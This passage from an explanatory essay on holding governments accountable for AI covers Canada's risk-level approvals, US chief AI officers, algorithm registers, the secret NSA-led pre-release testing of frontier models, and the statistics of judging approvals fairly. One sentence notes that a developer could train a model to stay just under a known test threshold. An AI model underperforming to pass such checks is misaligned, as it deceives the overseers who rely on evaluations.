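| I | Little or none; brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible | The system may | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse | A person | The department's top civil servant |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

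Higher levels also bring stricter rules on outside review, staff training and explanations. The approval rule is the most useful for accountability, because it prevents a minister or top official from later saying that a high-risk system was a technical matter for somebody else. If Australia had applied the same rules and rated Robodebt level III, the head of the department would have had to approve it, and a person would have had to make each final decision.

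It is less clear that requiring a human decision would have prevented the harm. At 20,000 letters a week, officials could easily have clicked to approve each one without reviewing it. The Dutch system would have met that requirement unchanged.

Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own systems. If the safeguards they plan earn at least 80% of the available points, the risk score falls by 15%. A system with a score of 55% then drops from level III to level II, so it no longer needs a person to make the decision or the top civil servant to approve it. A department that wants to avoid that approval therefore has a reason to rate its safeguards generously.

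Compliance is hard to judge from outside. In 2024 Canadian researchers counted 303 AI tools in use or in trials across the federal government, while departments had published fewer than twenty assessments. Many of those tools make no decisions about individuals, so the gap does not prove that departments broke the rules. But citizens had no easy way to find out whether a particular tool needed an assessment. In late 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which should help.

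### Chief AI officers

The United States relies more on a named person. Under rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, each federal agency must have a chief AI officer. Agencies must also identify "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit. They had a year to apply minimum practices to these uses, including testing before launch, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

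The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after explaining in writing why meeting it would raise overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. This process at least identifies who allowed the exception. But the same officer must also promote the agency's use of AI, which gives her a conflict of interest when she decides on waivers.

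Many chief AI officers have held a second post at the same time, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. An official with two jobs may have more influence than a newcomer with one, but she has less time to read test results. The rules do not give chief AI officers a fixed budget or a minimum number of staff, so whether they control the money, which is aviation's test for an accountable person, can vary by agency.

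Agencies have struggled even with the simpler task of listing their AI systems. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined lists from 20 agencies, covering about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies had given complete information on every use. A chief AI officer cannot answer for a system missing from her list. The audit came before the current rules, so it doesn't show how agencies are doing now.

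### Registers of algorithms

Public registers are meant to show citizens and legislators which systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022, partly in response to the benefits scandal. Britain made a similar scheme compulsory for central government departments in 2024.

Departments have been slow to fill AI registers. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations, and only 5% of the systems were in the national register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. In Britain, the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published 33 records by January 2025. Staffing was part of the problem there too, since about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

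A register would have done little to stop Robodebt, because the scheme was already notorious by the end of 2016, but it would have been more useful in the Dutch case. When parliament asked for everything about the risk model in 2021, the ministry found more than seventy documents but could not promise that the set was complete, because staff had kept most of them outside the central archives. A 2013 register entry listing nationality as an indicator would have given members of parliament something specific to question years earlier. The deputy ombudsman did question that indicator in 2013, but officials allayed the concern in private.

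### Testing frontier models in secret

Answering for a system that the government permits is different, because officials did not build it and may never see the harm it does. The American arrangement for testing frontier models is a hard case. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order telling a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration did not publish it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

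Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but a source said that neither term is clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

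The administration's case rests on security and consent. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and officials can classify the process for deciding. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test would show hostile governments which abilities American officials look for, and a developer could train a model to stay just under a known threshold. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a company that can refuse a review has less need of rules to protect it.

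Critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that the government had just used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but thinks the government could publish the rules while keeping its tests secret. Export controls on encryption have worked this way for decades, with the government publishing the key lengths that required a licence and keeping its assessment methods classified.

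Others object for different reasons. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank, who worries more about regulation, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. These critics want different policies, but they would all need to see the framework to argue for them.

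### Elections, legislatures, courts and inquiries

Policymakers usually answer for what they permit in one of four places, and secrecy affects each differently.

Elections are the bluntest way to hold officials accountable. The framework was not public when Americans voted in the November 2026 midterms, and few would have chosen a candidate because of it even if it had been. The Dutch election of 2021 suggests that voters may keep a prime minister whose government has just resigned over a scandal. Harm from a permitted technology may also appear only after the officials who allowed it have left office.

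Legislators can ask much more precise questions, if they know what to ask about. Britain's Treasury Committee could criticise the Bank of England's position on AI because it could examine that position. Congress can hold classified briefings and withhold money, but members cannot discuss in public what they learn in secret. One bill before Congress would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious AI incident. De Mooy also proposes that reviewers who fail to report as required should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The White House accord does not fill this gap in reporting to Congress, because it consists of promises by companies.

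Courts can review a government's refusal to allow a model more easily than its decision to clear one. A developer ordered to withdraw a model can challenge the order, but a voluntary review may produce no order to challenge, and a developer with more models to submit may prefer not to sue. Someone harmed by a model that officials had cleared would have even less chance in court, since American law generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy judgements. De Mooy would give developers a written explanation and an appeal to another authority, and would make release the default when the thirty days run out. That default would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers were short of staff.

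Inquiries can be the most thorough form of accountability. Australia's royal commission could compel witnesses and documents, and in less than a year it established what tribunals, an ombudsman and parliament had not. But it started three years after income averaging ended, and only because a new government wanted it. It also depended on records. If the NSA's reviewers write down what they tested, what they found and why they let a model go ahead, a later inquiry can judge their decisions even if the public cannot read the file for years.

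### Judging a permission fairly

An official who clears a model that later causes harm will look careless, even if she made a sensible decision. Suppose reviewers clear 50 models and correctly estimate that each has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. The chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If reviewers approve enough models that each carry a 2% risk of an incident, an incident becomes more likely than not, even if every estimate was right. If Congress punished the reviewers for it, they would learn to block useful models. An elected politician should answer for the separate decision about whether a 2% risk is acceptable.

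Results over many reviews are more informative. If five of the 50 models caused serious incidents, that would be strong evidence that the reviewers had underestimated the risk. If their estimates were right and the incidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.3%. Outsiders could make this comparison if the government published the number of models reviewed, the average estimated risk and the number of later incidents. De Mooy asks for similar yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Publishing any of these figures would not show a hostile government how to pass the test.
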